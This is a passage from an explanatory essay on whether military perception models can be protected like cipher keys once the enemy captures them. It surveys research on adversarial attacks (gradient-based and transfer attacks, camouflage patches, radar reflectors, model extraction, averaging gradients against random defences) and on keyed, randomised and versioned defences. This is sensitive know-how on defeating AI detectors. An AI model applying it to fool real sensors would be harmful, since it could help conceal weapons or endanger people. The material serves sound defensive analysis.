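The last premise, that some suitable system stays secure when the enemy knows everything except the key, holds reasonably well for recognising friends. For detecting or recognising enemies, none of these cases includes such a system. The closest substitute is a measurement that is hard to fake even when the enemy knows about it. Foil slows down almost as soon as it leaves the aircraft, so the enemy cannot use it to imitate a bomber's speed, however well he understands Doppler radar. Instead, he has to build a transmitter that returns a false frequency. Relying on such a measurement reduces the damage when the enemy captures a sensor, but the sensor's owner still has no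 key to change once the enemy has built that transmitter.

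## How much more can an enemy do once it has the model?

An enemy who captures a sensor with a perception model inside may also get the model's weights. He can then calculate how to fool the model instead of guessing. Experiments on images show that having the weights helps, but an attacker without them can often do almost as much damage by practising on a model of his own. In most of these experiments, the attacker only had to alter an image file. Fooling a camera or a radar in the field is harder, and having the weights does not remove the problems of distance, angle and light.

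### What the weights add

A recognition model turns an image into a score for each kind of object. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels enters the model as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. An attacker with the weights can calculate how much a slight increase in each number would raise or lower a score. The list of these rates of change is called the gradient.

The gradient lets the attacker make thousands of small changes that all push the score in the same direction. Suppose that raising any one of the image's 3,072 numbers by one unit moves the score by one unit, up for some numbers and down for others, and that he may change each number by one unit. If he knows the directions, he can move the score by 3,072 units. If he picks directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 55 units, the square root of 3,072. Knowing the directions therefore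 makes the same amount of alteration about 55 times as effective. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so he has to recalculate it as he goes.

An attacker who can only query the model can estimate the slopes by changing one number at a time and watching the score. That takes 3,073 queries for the small image, including one for the unaltered version, and over six million for a frame of high-definition video. Better search methods need far fewer. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes how the gradient speeds up one such search. The attacker uses it to pick the positions in a file that are worth changing, then tries several candidates, and trying more helps only up to a point.

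An enemy who neither has the model nor can query it has to develop his attacks on a substitute. How well they work on the target depends on how closely the substitute resembles it.

### RAND's five attackers

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of attacks on military AI, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much each piece of knowledge about a model helps an attacker. They trained a simple network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs, and it was right 73 per cent of the time. They then attacked it digitally with five levels of knowledge about the network. An attacker without the weights had to train a substitute network, and one who did not know the architecture guessed it wrongly.

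| What the attacker had | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Guessing at random among the ten classes would give 10 per cent accuracy, so even the least informed attacker made the network nearly useless. An attacker who already had the architecture and the training data could lower accuracy by only two more percentage points with the weights. Having all the inside knowledge lowered accuracy by ten percentage points more than the least informed attacker managed.

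The real gap may be wider. The photographs in the collection are very alike, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have made the attacker's substitute unusually similar to the original. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 per cent. An enemy who has never seen an image from the target's sensor could easily face a bigger mismatch.

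Knowing part of the design mattered more in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which tested attacks on models that spot faked images. With one of its two attack methods, attacks succeeded about 22 percentage points more often when the attacker's substitute model and the target shared a backbone, the general-purpose network on which engineers build a detector. Shared pretraining, the first stage of training, added about nine points. These are not military models, but developers of any detector may start from a public backbone to save work, and an enemy could then guess an important part of the design without capturing anything.

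Zhang and colleagues advise the US Department of Defense to prioritize protecting weights and training data, though they concede in a note that revealing such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage. The advice makes more sense as a way to make more work for the enemy. Without the training data, he has to find and label thousands of pictures himself, and the accuracy figures don't measure that work.

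### Aerial photographs, infrared and radar

Three newer studies compare attacks with and without the weights on images closer to those from military sensors.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes using an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs so that they would blend with the scene and escape a detector. The team, which included researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, tuned the generator against one detector and then tried the results on others. One of the two test sets was made up of aerial photographs from Selwyn, New Zealand.

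In *CDUPatch* (2025), Long and Jiang, of the Chinese Academy of Military Science, and their colleagues designed a single coloured pattern to fool detectors in both visible and infrared light. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so a printed pattern also creates a pattern of heat. For the comparison, the researchers added the pattern digitally to vehicles in drone images.

In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image of the ground. The attacker places metal reflectors on and around a vehicle so that a neural network mistakes it for another type.

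| Study | Measure | Attacker has the weights | Attacker uses a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Detection score out of 100, about 98 without an attack | 12 to 23 | 11 to 39 |
| Long and colleagues | Share of detections suppressed | 58 to 70% | 45 to 57% |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Share of radar images misread | 69% for the main model | Varies widely, 77% in one case |

In the infrared and visible test, attacks designed on substitutes kept nearly four-fifths of the effect, averaging 51 per cent against 64 for attacks designed on the target model itself. In the other two studies, some attacks worked better on a model they were not designed for. Camouflage tuned against a detector called ViTDet cut the score of another, Faster R-CNN, to 11.4, while camouflage tuned against Faster R-CNN itself cut it only to 22.9. Having the weights therefore does not guarantee the attacker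 the best attack. But it can't leave him worse off, because he can also train a substitute, try both attacks on the captured model and keep the better one.

Some kind of calculation clearly helps the attacker. When Lemeire and colleagues placed the reflectors at random, while covering every direction, they fooled the network only 7.4 per cent of the time. In the corresponding test by Long and colleagues, random patches suppressed between 2 and 11 per cent of detections. But in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, a random patch on a car's roof cut the detection score from 56 to 20, and a patch designed with full knowledge of the detector cut it to 6. Much of the effect in that test came from covering part of the car, which requires no knowledge of the model.

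An enemy who captures the model still lacks some of the most useful information, such as where the next aircraft or satellite will be. The 69 per cent in the radar simulation is for an attacker who does not know the direction from which the radar will look. When the attacker knew the viewing angles exactly, the figure rose to as much as 99 per cent, even with a single reflector.

Attacks that edit the pixels of a radar image have a similar success rate. In *SRAW-Attack* (2026), three standard methods with full access to the weights had average success rates between 70 and 73 per cent across eight networks. To use them, an enemy would need to get into the system that carries the images. Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder with that access could launch more destructive attacks.

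### From image files to real vehicles

RAND also tried a physical attack. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the three detectors. The patches reduced detection to nearly zero in the digital version of the test, but in the field they stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

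The attacker already had the weights, so something else limited the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an enemy might need patches the size of football fields to hide something from a distant aircraft, which would rule out hiding moving vehicles. But their test has weaknesses. Two of the three detectors were not designed for desert scenes, and none had a category for Jeeps. One often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

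They also calculate that if a patch worked in 99 per cent of video frames, the detector would still spot a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames a second. This assumes that the detector's errors in successive frames are unrelated. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the detector could lose the vehicle for much longer.

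Long and colleagues got their patches to work from farther away, and put the outer limit at 90 to 100 metres, about three times RAND's 100 feet. They also report that a patch hid a car from a detector it had not been designed against, but they give only examples, not a success rate. Even 100 metres is very close for a surveillance aircraft, which flies at 25,000 feet in RAND's scenario, but a small attack drone does come that close.

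Results can vary a lot within a single test. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer* gives physical results that it credits to an earlier paper. When cars with printed roof patches were filmed from about 40 metres above a street, the detector kept 20 to 34 per cent of its usual confidence. In a car park filmed from 60 metres, the figure ranged from 21 to 75 per cent. The paper's abstract gives only the street range.

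An attacker can fool a detector in the physical world without having the model's weights. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) used a black-box search to design cold patches that hide pedestrians from infrared detectors, and it reports success in 92.59 per cent of physical tests. Other recent tests used miniatures. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) put camouflage on a 1:18 scale model of a vehicle and fooled three groups of detectors between 66 and 73 per cent of the time. Fang and colleagues projected their camouflage onto small 3D-printed models and saw the detector's confidence fall. Miniatures can be used to test a pattern's colours and the camera's angle, but they cannot reproduce the haze and poor resolution of a long-range photograph.

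Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on synthetic aperture radar. In RAND's simulated test, adding a reflector to the centre of each vehicle lowered the detection score from 57 to 32, but after the team retrained the model on such images, it scored 56. Bright reflectors also draw a human analyst's attention to the vehicles.

### Reconstructing a model from its answers

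An enemy without the weights may be able to work them out from the model's outputs, as Rejewski worked out the Enigma's wiring from its messages. Researchers call this model extraction.

Many networks consist of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs. A unit outputs zero when the sum is negative and a value proportional to the sum when it is positive. The network's output changes along a straight line until a unit switches on or off. The line then bends, and the size of the bend reveals that unit's weights.

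Take a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and one such unit:

output = *x* + 3 × max(0, 2*x* − *y* − 1)

When 2*x* − *y* is less than 1, the unit is off and the output is *x*. When it is more than 1, the output is 7*x* − 3*y* − 3. An attacker who makes small changes to the inputs on either side of the bend finds that the slope for *x* goes from 1 to 7 and the slope for *y* from 0 to −3. The differences, 6 and −3, are in the same ratio as the unit's weights, 2 and −1. He cannot tell whether the unit has weights of 2 and −1 and a multiplier of 3, or weights of 6 and −3 and a multiplier of 1. This doesn't matter, because both networks give the same answers to every query.

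In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer in this way and then uses it to recover the next. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov did this in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) for a network with 100,000 parameters, using about three million queries. In 2023 a team that included the cryptographer Adi Shamir extended the method to a network with more than a million parameters. YOLOv3, the detector in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer*, has about 60 million parameters and a more complicated structure.

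Both extractions relied on choosing the inputs exactly and reading the outputs to many decimal places. An enemy watching a guided weapon from outside can do neither. At best he sees which way it turned, and he may lose a vehicle each time he observes it. Even at one clean observation a minute, he would need more than five years to make three million observations.

Capturing the weapon would make it much easier for an enemy to query the model. Engineers could put the sensor on a bench and show it one image after another. At 30 images a second, three million queries would take just over a day. Locking the weights inside a chip therefore protects them only partly if the chip will still process any image the enemy feeds it. The enemy would still have to read the outputs precisely enough, and the network might be too large for the method.

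The enemy may not need the exact weights. He can train a substitute to imitate the captured model's answers, or search for an input that fools it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 contest to get past black-box detectors of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing.

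### Should testers assume that the enemy has the model?

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They advise anyone who tests a defence against adversarial examples to assume that the attacker knows everything about it. The owner may keep a small secret, but only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the model.

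Weaker tests had often misled researchers. Some defences only disrupted the gradient calculation, so standard attacks failed and the model looked safe. An attacker who knew about the defence could recover the gradient through queries or calculate it from a different measure of error. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse does not follow.

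Carlini and colleagues give a second reason, which applies even when there is no enemy. Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but someone with full access to the model who searches for failures might find one quickly.

Apruzzese and colleagues object that researchers are preparing for attackers who rarely appear. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks known for decades.

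The researchers admit in their conference slides that they cannot yet prove that real attackers do not compute gradients. Their phishing data could not have settled the question because it contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. A perfect adversarial example would have made the detector confidently wrong, so the page would not have been in the sample. The incident database is similarly limited to attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Armed forces seldom publicise such failures, and the German navy did not recognise that its ciphers had been compromised.

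The critics' point about expense and effort is harder to answer. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences, of which only three gave a cost in money and none counted the human effort. An attacker will normally choose the method that works with the least money and effort, and RAND's experiment with speaker recognition shows how simple that method can be. Reducing the sampling rate of a recording cut the model's accuracy from 82 to 32 per cent, and adding static cut it to 56, while calculated noise cut it only to 70. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had calculated the noise to fool a transcription model, but the two simpler methods needed no model at all.

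Recent critics take the same view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on models that detect intruders in computer networks, argues that real attackers cannot see the model's gradients and that its owners never meant outsiders to query it. It considers simple, blind alterations the most practical attack. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many threats do not justify building a robust model, either because an attack is unlikely or because a measure outside the model works better. They accept that some owners need one.

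*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* argues that an attacker without gradients would probably follow much the same search, picking changes at random instead of calculating them, but it does not test this assumption. If it holds, a white-box test is a quick way to find what a patient attacker will find eventually. Results on aerial images give the assumption some support. Attackers without the weights did considerable damage there too, and the gaps between their transfer attacks and white-box attacks were small.

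Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of system in mind. A phishing filter or an intrusion detector usually runs on its owner's computers, and an outsider would have to break in to get the weights. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that, for an attacker with such access, a cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical adversarial attack. The critics' advice to look first at simple tricks and computer security seems right for these systems. But a missile or drone carries its model into enemy territory, where it can be recovered, so it is much more realistic to assume that the enemy has the weights.

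For military systems, the two kinds of test complement each other. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection but also recommends that testers attack the AI component itself. Zhang and colleagues urge the Department of Defense to replicate published attacks, in simulation or physically, to find out which ones matter in practice. They could not reproduce some of the published attacks themselves, and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

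## Does a perception model have anything that works like a key?

An army that loses a cipher machine can change the key and keep using its other machines. If it loses a drone with the perception model intact, it needs a similar way to protect the rest of the fleet. Researchers have proposed several secrets it could change. Some would slow an enemy down, but none protects a captured model as well as a key protects a good cipher.

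### What makes a good key

A good key is small enough to distribute easily. The enemy cannot predict it, even from earlier keys, and the owner can replace it quickly. Most importantly, it is sufficient, meaning the system stays secure even when the enemy knows everything else.

Carlini and colleagues give an example of a secret that would make a bad key. A model adds the same hidden random numbers to its output every time. Suppose an attacker shows it a clear picture of a truck that should score 0.75, and the model returns 0.95. He subtracts and learns that the hidden number is 0.20, which the model will also add for every later picture.

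A cipher key can be any random number, as long as the receiver has the same one. A perception model's weights have to fit the things it has to recognize, because a network with random weights cannot tell a tank from a tree. The owner therefore has much less freedom to change the weights than to change a key.

### The weights

The weights resemble a key in that they are secret numbers that come out differently each time the owner trains the network. They are much larger than a key, though. The 60 million parameters of the detector YOLOv3 would take up about 240 megabytes at four bytes each. A more important difference is that an attacker doesn't need the exact weights. A substitute model that makes the same mistakes is enough, whereas a modern cipher key produces nonsense if even one digit is wrong.

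*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* measured how well a new set of weights protects a model from attack. It tested Magika, which identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. With the actual weights, an attacker could make Magika misidentify 90 per cent of files by changing a few bytes. When the researchers retrained the model from a different random start, attacks built on one version succeeded against another only 35 per cent of the time, with ten bytes changed. But an attacker can train several versions of his own and look for changes that fool all of them. With enough versions, these attacks worked almost as well as attacks built with the real weights, because he could predict the model's weaknesses without knowing its weights.

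### Scrambling the input with a secret key

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes giving the network a key. The system rearranges each image's pixels in an order that depends on the key before passing the image to the network. The owner trains the network on images scrambled in the same way, so it learns to recognise objects in what looks like static to a person. The scrambling scatters any alteration that an attacker designed for an ordinary network.

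The test images had 28 by 28 pixels, which can be arranged in about 10¹⁹³⁰ orders. That is equivalent to a key of about 6,400 bits, compared with 76 for the naval Enigma. The number of keys is a poor guide to security here, as it is with simple substitution ciphers.

Taran and colleagues excluded white-box attackers, who know everything about the system. They argued that no system is secure without some secret, so a defence against such attackers would rarely be of practical use. Their attacker knew the design and the training data and could see the final answers, but could not observe anything inside the system. They thought this assumption reasonable for recognition systems that run on protected servers or special chips.

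They also warned that an attacker who could see the scrambled image would easily discover the key. For images this small, two test pictures would be enough. A pixel can have 256 levels of brightness, so the attacker can label the pixels in the first picture by brightness and use the second to tell apart those that had to share a label. He then looks at where each label appears in the scrambled images.

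Rusu, Calian and colleagues set a harder test in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022). Their attacker has the weights and everything else except the key. He replaces the secret scrambling step with a small network of his own and trains that network, leaving the stolen weights unchanged, until the combined model recognises ordinary pictures. This gives him a complete model whose gradients he can calculate, even though he never learns the key.

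Rusu and colleagues tried this on a 2021 defence that shuffled pixels within blocks and was closely related to the original proposal. The defended network's accuracy fell from 96.98 per cent to zero. The key stayed secret, but the weights contained enough information to replace it.

Their own defence, LINAC, did better. For each image, it trains a tiny network to reproduce the colours, starting from values that a 64-bit key determines, and then passes that network's internal values to the main network. The attack reduced accuracy from 93.08 to 35.32 per cent. Across 100,000 wrong keys, the main network was right about 30 per cent of the time on average, and 57 per cent with the best of them. Blind guessing among ten classes would be right 10 per cent of the time. A wrong key to a good cipher gives the codebreaker no such partial success. Rusu and colleagues did not claim that LINAC was robust.

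Newer work has the same difficulty. *SpanKey* (2026) describes a way to lock a network so that it works properly only for users with a secret key. The paper says that the lock gives no cryptographic guarantee, and that an attacker with the weights could feasibly bypass it without knowing the key.

### A keyed defence in service

Google uses a secret key to protect the model that identifies files in Gmail. The researchers first tried hiding which parts of a file the model reads, but attackers raised their success rate above 90 per cent by training up to 4,096 substitute models with different guesses about those parts. The researchers then put each block of 16 bytes through one round of AES, a standard cipher, before passing it to the model. Against this version, an attacker who had trained 512 substitutes with his own keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time.

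AES normally uses at least ten rounds, but each extra round made the model less accurate. A cipher can destroy every pattern in a message because the receiver will restore them, but a scrambler for a neural network has to leave some for the network to learn, which an attacker may also be able to use.

The researchers think that one round was tolerable because file types differ so much, and they don't know whether the method would work for harder tasks. Telling armoured vehicles apart in poor light is probably one of them. The defence also depends on the key staying on Google's servers. The researchers concede that an attacker with full access to the system could still succeed.

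### When the key is inside the captured device

A sensor that works on its own needs the key for every image, so it has to carry the key. An enemy who takes the sensor apart may find the key and the weights together. Even if the chip prevents him from extracting the key, he can still query the intact sensor.

As a partial answer to this, Taran and colleagues suggested that each self-driving car have its own key and its own separately trained network. The key from a captured car would then be of limited use against the others. The owner would have to train a separate network for every car, which the researchers acknowledged would make training more complex.

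### Random choices at run time

A sensor could generate new random numbers for each image and use them to add noise, crop the picture or choose a filter. An enemy cannot capture these numbers in advance because they do not exist yet. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of secret if the attacker is assumed to know how the system draws the numbers. This secret is small, unpredictable and automatically replaced, so it has the first three properties of a good key.

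It usually fails on the fourth. An attacker with the model can run it many times on the same image and average the gradients. If the useful part of a gradient has size 1 and the randomness adds an error of about 10, he learns little from a single run, but averaging 10,000 runs reduces the error to about 0.1. He can then look for an alteration that works for most of the random choices, much as a jammer can cover every possible delay of a radar pulse without predicting the next one.

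In practice, an attacker may need far fewer runs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages. Adding noise to the page kept accuracy at 39.6 per cent when the attacker did not know about the defence. Accuracy fell to 12.1 per cent when the attacker knew about it and averaged only two random draws at each step. With JPEG compression, which has no secret, accuracy fell from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent.

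The more elaborate defences have a mixed record. A diffusion purifier uses an image generator to add noise to a picture, then reconstruct a clean version for the classifier. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the paper that introduced one such system reported 70.64 per cent accuracy under attack. *Demystifying* also says that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) cites later studies in which stronger attacks substantially reduced the protection. Thorough tests had been difficult because calculating full gradients through the purifier could exhaust a computer's memory, and *MEFA* offers a way to avoid this.

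An attacker may not need the same purifier the target uses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that different purifiers have similar weaknesses. A fairly simple attack built using one purifier carried over to others better than attacks designed for purifiers did.

*DRIFT* (2025) reports the best recent figure for a random or filtering defence in these studies. Its defence kept about 60 per cent accuracy on one network, while older methods, including one that applied random transformations, fell close to zero under attacks designed for them. Its developers tested it themselves, though, and several earlier defences also looked strong until other researchers attacked them. Even if the figure holds, the network would still misidentify roughly two in five images.

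Randomness may help more with video than with single pictures, because it would make the detector's errors less alike from frame to frame. If a sensor running at 30 frames a second made a new random choice for each frame, a pattern that beat 90 per cent of the choices would still leave the vehicle detectable in about three frames a second. A pattern that beat every choice would hide the vehicle in every frame.

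### A hidden set of models

The owner can also switch between whole networks. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes a pool of networks that jointly check measurements from a power grid. The owner replaces the pool periodically so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. This is similar to changing cipher keys on a schedule, but a drone would have to carry its pool, while a power company can keep its pool in a control room.

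*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) describes a defence that uses four networks, each trained on images scrambled with a different key. When all four always voted, a standard set of attacks cut their accuracy on a large collection of photographs from about 80 to 7 per cent. When the system chose three or four of them at random to vote, accuracy was about 67 per cent under the same attacks.

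The random choice seems to account for almost all of the difference. It is a secret of only a little over two bits, because there are just five ways to choose three or four networks from four. An enemy who had captured all four networks and their keys could design an attack against all five combinations at once. The standard attacks were not designed for this defence, so they don't show how well it would resist such an attack.

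### A different model in each sensor

Unlike Enigma machines, sensors do not have to match one another. Two drones can carry quite different neural networks, as long as both can recognise a tank.

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) each describe a way to give every device its own variant of a finished master model without training a new network for it. The first method, VeilNN, rearranges the network's layers and alters its weights. The second, BMO, treats the weights leading into each unit as an arrow and adds random noise to the arrow's direction without changing its length.

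If all devices had the same model, an attack that worked on one would work on all of them. With variants, the success rate depended on what the attacker had:

| Method | Attack built on one captured device, used on others | Attack built on the master model |
|---|---|---|
| VeilNN | 46% | 80% |
| BMO at full strength | 11% | 54% |

BMO's figures look better partly because its test was harder for the attacker. In VeilNN's test, the attacker succeeded by causing any wrong answer, whereas in BMO's the attacker had to cause a particular wrong answer. An enemy hiding a missile launcher will usually be satisfied with any wrong answer. The variation also lowers accuracy, by about 3 percentage points on average for VeilNN and by up to 6.55 for BMO.

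The master model is therefore more useful to the enemy than any single device. The owner can keep it at headquarters, but both papers warn that an attacker could reconstruct it by comparing many variants. If each variant is the master plus independent random noise, the average of 25 captured variants has only a fifth of the noise of one. VeilNN changes the layers partly to make this comparison harder. But the protection would still weaken as more devices were lost, and an army would lose many devices of a type it uses in large numbers.

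### Retraining after a loss

Retraining a perception model is the closest equivalent to changing a cipher key. The owner withdraws the lost model and gives every device a new one. But retraining on the same data with different settings may achieve little. In the VeilNN tests, this kind of retraining stopped 44 per cent of the weakest attacks carried over from another copy and 30 per cent of the strongest.

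Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, tried to make the versions differ more by adding secret training data. They used an image generator to make pictures unrelated to the task, adjusted them so that the network would process them in an unusual way, and labelled them as one of the ordinary classes. The extra pictures amounted to a fifth of that class's original data. Along with the useful features, the network learned some irrelevant ones that the owner could change from one version to the next.

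Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The researchers trained 50 versions for each of three tasks and picked a sequence of eight. On average, attacks built on one version worked on another 19 per cent of the time for everyday objects, 13 per cent for skin cancers and 2 per cent for faces. These attackers appear to have wanted a particular wrong answer. Ding and colleagues write that their results also hold for attackers who would accept any error, but such attacks generally transfer between models more easily, so the rates would probably be higher.

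The protection weakened as the attacker collected more versions. For everyday objects, an attacker who had the first seven versions could fool the eighth 75.2 per cent of the time. An army that lost one sensor a month and replaced the model each time would reach version eight after seven months. An enemy who captures old keys to a good cipher learns nothing about the next key, but each captured model helps in attacking its successor, because all the versions have learned the same task from mostly the same data.

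Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, had already found a way to make the versions last longer. An attack built on a leaked model tends to fit that model unusually well. Their system, Neo, therefore compares how the old and new versions respond to each input and rejects inputs that fit the old one suspiciously closely. It could withstand seven to ten leaks before attacks began to succeed too often. Attacks designed to evade the filter usually reduced that number by less than one. By adding a filter of this kind to their eighth version, Ding and colleagues cut the attacker's success rate from 75.2 to 22.5 per cent.

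These results are encouraging, but Shan and colleagues had servers in mind and assumed that an attacker could query the new version only a limited number of times. An enemy who captures a device with that version can query it as often as he likes, although the owner would then need another version anyway because the new model has been captured too. The tests also used altered image files, so it is unclear how well the filter would recognise a painted vehicle.

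### How long does a new version take?

Computing time may not be the main problem. Ding and colleagues needed 334 seconds on one graphics card for each pass through the skin-cancer pictures. At an illustrative 100 passes, one version would take a little over nine hours. The pool of 50 would take 19 days on one card, or a little over nine hours on 50 cards. Making the secret pictures took less than 15 minutes per version.

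The owner can also train spare versions in advance and switch as soon as he learns of a loss, as Ding and colleagues recommend. He has to store the spares somewhere safe, because if every sensor carried the next three versions, an enemy who captured one sensor would get those too, just as the München's captors got its future keys.

Collecting new data can take much longer. Shan and colleagues mention a set of 10,015 skin pictures that took 20 years to assemble. Armies can photograph vehicles faster than that, but they may have few pictures of an enemy's newest ones in the right weather and from the right angle. Secret training data avoids this delay because the owner can reuse the original pictures. Shan and colleagues also warn that new data may not solve the problem, since models trained on different data often have the same weaknesses.

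The published training times leave out testing the new model in a real sensor and getting it to the troops. A cipher clerk does not have to test whether Tuesday's key works as well as Monday's, but two versions of a targeting model can have the same average accuracy and still make different mistakes, so the owner needs to check whether the new one confuses ambulances with trucks. A drone that returns to base every day can then get the new file within hours, but a missile sealed in a container on a ship may have to wait until someone can connect it to a computer.

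These steps all prolong the exposure. If testing and delivery take three months and the army loses a sensor every month, the enemy may have a copy of the new version before the last unit receives it.

### Reprogramming a threat library

Air forces already update some sensors in this way. A radar warning receiver shows a pilot which radars are tracking the aircraft. It measures the frequency and pulse pattern of each signal and compares them with a stored threat library. When an enemy introduces a new radar or starts using a wartime reserve mode, specialists can record the signal, add an entry, test the new library and send it to the squadrons.

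This is easier than retraining a network because the library consists of separate entries. Engineers who add one radar can focus their tests on that entry and similar ones. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many answers, so training it to recognise one new vehicle may change how it handles the old ones.

Neither update works quite like a new key. The contents of a threat library have to match the enemy's radars, so the owner cannot replace them with random values after a capture. If the enemy learns from a captured library that the receiver does not recognise one of his radars, the owner can add it, but a new entry does not take away what he has learned about which measurements the receiver relies on. Reprogramming responds to what the enemy does, and it works best when an organisation is already recording signals, testing files and delivering them.

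### What remains without a key

An owner without a good key has to delay the enemy's access to the model and limit what one loss exposes. Encrypting the stored weights is a sensible start, and it uses a real key that is small, random and easy to replace. A crew could load the key just before launch, so an enemy who overran the depot would find only unreadable files.

A running sensor, however, has to decrypt the weights to use them. *Mind Your Boundaries* points out that many ways of protecting a model no longer work once the weights are in working memory, where an attacker can copy them. Shan and colleagues mention special hardware that isolates a model while it runs, but they also cite attacks that steal models through traces in a graphics processor's memory.

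A chip can also leak information through its power consumption, much as the Bell cipher mixer did through electrical spikes. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tested a disguise that altered the power pattern in a fixed, published way. One of the attacker's models was right 45.5 per cent of the time at first, but 56.5 per cent after training on disguised examples. The paper concludes that a fixed disguise is only obfuscation, and that a fresh secret pattern for each calculation would be more likely to work. This randomness would protect the chip's contents but would not make the model harder to fool.

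| Measure | What it can delay | What it cannot delay |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Reading the weights of a device that is switched off and holds no key | Copying them from memory while the device runs |
| Tamper resistance | Opening the chip and reading its memory | Showing images to the intact sensor and watching its answers |
| Erasure on loss | All study of the model, if it works in time | Study of a device whose electronics failed before the erasure |
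| Limited distribution | The first capture, and the spread of damage from it | Use of a model that the enemy already has |
| Loss reporting | Nothing on the enemy's side; it lets the owner respond sooner | Use of a model that someone copied unnoticed |

Erasure serves the same purpose as printing codebooks in red ink that dissolves in seawater. It has the same weakness as the hurried destruction aboard the Magdeburg, because it has to work when other things are already going wrong. A missile may land intact because its battery failed, and the same failure could stop it from erasing its memory.

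Limited distribution is more dependable because it does not rely on the lost device. Suppose an army has 1,000 sensors and gives each group of 100 its own model. The first loss then fully exposes 100 sensors instead of all 1,000. The other 900 are still at some risk from attacks that carry over from the captured model.

All the plans for replacing a model depend on the owner knowing he has lost it. Ding and colleagues assume that he does, which they consider realistic because servers have intrusion alarms and keep records of who opened which file. A missile that misses its target leaves no such record, so its owner may not know whether it broke up, sank or came down where the enemy could collect it. He could change the model after every unexplained miss, but he might then use up eight versions in a week.
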